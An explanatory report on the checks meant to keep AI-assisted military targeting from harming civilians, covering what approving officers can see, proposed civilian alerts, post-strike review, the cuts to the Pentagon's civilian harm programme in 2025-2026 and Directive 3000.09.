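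There is little evidence for red teams in targeting, and some cases suggest that dissent alone is not enough to stop a strike. The participant who warned about children near the West Mosul target in March 2016 was right, and so was the officer on the Vincennes who thought the aircraft might be commercial, but both attacks went ahead. A reviewer therefore needs the authority to pause a strike and some information that the strike team has not already interpreted.

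The downside of review depends on how often the reviewer objects to valid targets. Suppose 10 of 100 proposed strikes are aimed at civilians. A reviewer who blocks half of those and a tenth of the other 90 stops five mistaken strikes and nine valid ones.

### What the approving officer sees

Many armed forces rely on a person's approval as the main safeguard against software errors. How well this works depends largely on what that person can see. Suppose a system proposes ten vehicles as targets, all with the summary "rocket launcher, 92%, near a known base". Nine are launchers and one is a bread van. An officer who sees only the summaries cannot tell which is the van, however carefully he reads them. If he rejects half at random, he has an even chance of sparing the van, but he also lets four or five launchers go.

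A summary usually leaves out much of the data about a vehicle. If the system omitted a photograph of the bakery's name on the van, officers cannot recover that information, however carefully they review the summary. Devitt argues that people who cannot critically engage with an AI's output are not informed enough to be responsible for the decision, even if they are formally "in the loop". Approval may also make others more confident without reducing the error, since people in the overtrust experiments often deferred to worthless advice. More reviewers may not help if they all depend on the same material, as those at Minab apparently did.

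The officer would be a better check if he saw the original images, the scores for other classes and the age of each record, and could consult a source the system had not used. At five minutes per target, reviewing this material for 1,000 targets would take 83 hours. That is little work for a large staff, but a serious delay for one officer on the first day of a war.

### The last minute

Just before releasing a weapon, a crew can look again from farther out or from another angle. In one of Lewis and Ilachinski's examples, an attack helicopter's crew saw two people digging in a road that military forces often used, and thought they might be planting a bomb. The crew had no pressing need to fire, so they moved the helicopter. From the new position, they could clearly see that the two were children, and they held fire.

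Drone operators tend to zoom in during the final moments, which makes it easier to miss people approaching. Forces in Afghanistan tried switching to a wider view before deciding to fire. With the camera in the earlier example, doubling the width of the view to 230 m puts the nearest edge 115 m from the target. Someone running at 4 m/s would take about 29 seconds to cover that distance, longer than the 20 seconds the weapon needs, so the operator could in principle see anyone who might arrive on foot. A car at 50 km/h would need only about eight seconds. The wider view also reduces a person to fewer than three pixels, barely enough for detection. A second aircraft, if available, avoids this trade-off.

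### Alerts for civilians

Lewis and Ilachinski propose that software take over some of this watching. They suggest four alerts as starting points:

- One would warn a crew that somebody had entered the area around the target.
- Another would compare the latest images with those behind the estimate of civilian harm, and report changes such as extra cars beside a house.
- A third would warn that the vehicle on the screen was no longer the one that analysts had identified.
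- The last would recognise protective symbols such as the red cross.

The first alert is the most promising for existing software, because it requires finding people rather than judging their status. Lewis and Ilachinski think this alert, perhaps combined with an automatic pause, might have given the strike cell in Kabul more time to examine the courtyard, though trees hid part of the scene. The third alert would catch a swapped vehicle, but not one wrongly linked to a target from the start, as happened in Kabul.

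There is little evidence that anyone has fielded these alerts and measured their effect on civilians. Australian forces found symbol recognition useful in field experiments, according to Lewis and Ilachinski, who give no error rates. They wrote in 2022 that they did not see any military seeking capabilities for their value in protecting civilians.

The American military has since developed two related tools. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes one, based on the Maven Smart System, that gives commanders a fuller picture of the civilian environment. One official called it a "better layer of protection". The other, an AI assistant for civilian assessments, reportedly cut the time needed to produce them by 97% in an Army exercise, which would shorten a ten-hour assessment to 18 minutes. That figure doesn't measure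 whether the assistant found the civilians. Staff who read only its summary would have the same problem as the officer with ten identical vehicles.

### After the strike

Analysts and developers cannot tell which of their judgements were wrong unless they know whom a strike killed. The coalition against ISIS rarely collected this information on the ground. In the 1,311 credibility assessments that Khan obtained, assessors interviewed witnesses or survivors in only two cases and visited the site in one. Captain Urban of Central Command replied that investigators may be unable to visit a site or interview people in hostile territory. That is fair for a village under ISIS control, but assessors could have telephoned some survivors or visited the site after the fighting.

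They often relied on video instead, sometimes from the same aircraft that had misled the strike team. Rescuers often held back for fear of a second strike, so a short video might end before they brought anyone out. One analyst told Khan that superiors would order the cameras pointed elsewhere when "they knew if they'd just hit a bad target".

Units often investigated their own strikes. One Special Operations unit gave a single paragraph of explanation for rejecting a report that a strike near Raqqa in December 2016 had killed as many as nine civilians.

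Outsiders offered the coalition better information, with limited success. In Responsible Statecraft's *In many cases, our attempts to help US track civilian deaths went nowhere*, Airwars describes 70 cases in which the coalition asked it for details and the resulting assessment later became public. The coalition accepted that it had harmed civilians in three. In at least 18, it had rejected the claim before Airwars replied, and there is no evidence that it reopened any of those. The coalition probably asked for help mostly with unclear cases, so three out of 70 is not a fair estimate of how often it accepted claims in general.

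When assessors used information from the ground, it brought the military's casualty counts closer to those of outside investigators. About 37% of the claims the military accepted came from earlier ground investigations by journalists or other organisations, and in those cases its death tolls roughly matched the investigators'. In the other accepted cases, Khan's reporting found nearly twice as many civilian casualties as the military had acknowledged.

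Poor review can also damage a classifier. Suppose 20 of 100 strikes kill only civilians, and reviewers discover five of these. The official error rate is then 5% instead of 20%. If developers train the next version of the software on the other 95 strikes as examples of correctly identified fighters, 15 of those examples, or about 16%, will be wrong.

People's assumptions can persist in the same way. Some coalition officers believed that residents left their homes when they heard aircraft. When the officers saw nobody outside, they took this as a sign that nobody was there, but neighbours often gathered in one house. Lewis and Ilachinski add that the models used to estimate civilian casualties are not adjusted to fit the results of real strikes.

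Afghanistan offers the best evidence that feedback can work. In 2009 a military team led by CNA began analysing incidents during the war and recommending changes to the rules. Civilian harm fell by 20% within a year and kept falling, and harm per operation also fell when the team could measure it. In January 2011 CNA noticed the rates rising, the headquarters changed its operations, and the rates fell again. These results are consistent with feedback saving lives, but there was no comparison group, CNA was assessing its own advice, and an unusually bad month is often followed by a better one anyway.

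The analysis also found that one precaution had led to more civilians being harmed overall. Forces in Afghanistan had stopped firing warning shots because a few had hurt civilians, but this removed one of the only ways to warn drivers approaching a checkpoint or convoy.

### The American programme, 2022 to 2026

In August 2022, at the direction of Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin, the Pentagon released the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which was meant to build many of these checks into the armed forces. CIVIC and the Stimson Center (2024) later studied its progress. The Pentagon opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress wrote into law in 2023, according to Hunke, who manages CIVIC's US programme. Every combatant command, the type of headquarters that directs American operations, also employed specialists to advise commanders. A planned database would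 have recorded civilian harm in a standard form so that staff could look for patterns.

The cuts began before the programme was complete. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that on the first day of the second Trump administration, officials received orders to plan the centre's "disestablishment", though its formal closure required Congress's approval. *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025) reports that the Army merged it into other policy offices in June 2025. One official called this streamlining and another called it "strategic sidelining".

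The centre's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to its annual report, which The Intercept obtained. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and work on the database stopped.

In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general published a report on the plan, *Evaluation of the DoW's Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2026). DoW stands for Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. According to Stars and Stripes (2026), the report found that the Pentagon had made progress until 2025 but then effectively shut down parts of the plan, although Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no decision to do so. An analysis in Just Security concludes from the report that the Pentagon is violating its own policy and federal law. The centre's former chief of harm assessments called the report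 a "whitewash", according to The Intercept (2026).

The loss of staff and records made it harder to learn from the war with Iran. In May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said he knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties after 13,629 munitions had been used. Airwars had by then recorded hundreds of incidents. Cooper also said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. Officials told The Intercept that the centre's remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the strike on the school in Minab. After the American attack on Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to report civilian casualties to the responsible command and learned that the command had no way to receive such reports.

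The number of deaths the full programme would have prevented is harder to estimate. The centre had little time to show its value before the cuts, and one defence official thought Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined it even if it had been fully staffed. But the commanders who worked with the programme all opposed the cuts, according to ProPublica reporting that Fadel (2026) discusses with one of the outlet's reporters in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*. Hegseth's Pentagon had asked them to choose between cutting the programme's staff by 65%, keeping only a small central office, and abolishing it. By the end of August 2026, the Pentagon was considering a partial restoration.

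### The rule on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main rule on weapons that select their own targets is Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The directive's definitions were still under debate in 2026.

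The directive sets no maximum rate at which a weapon may mistake civilians for combatants. Its senior review is for weapons that attack without further human approval, so that review would not normally apply to a decision-support system such as Maven, whose suggestions a person approves.
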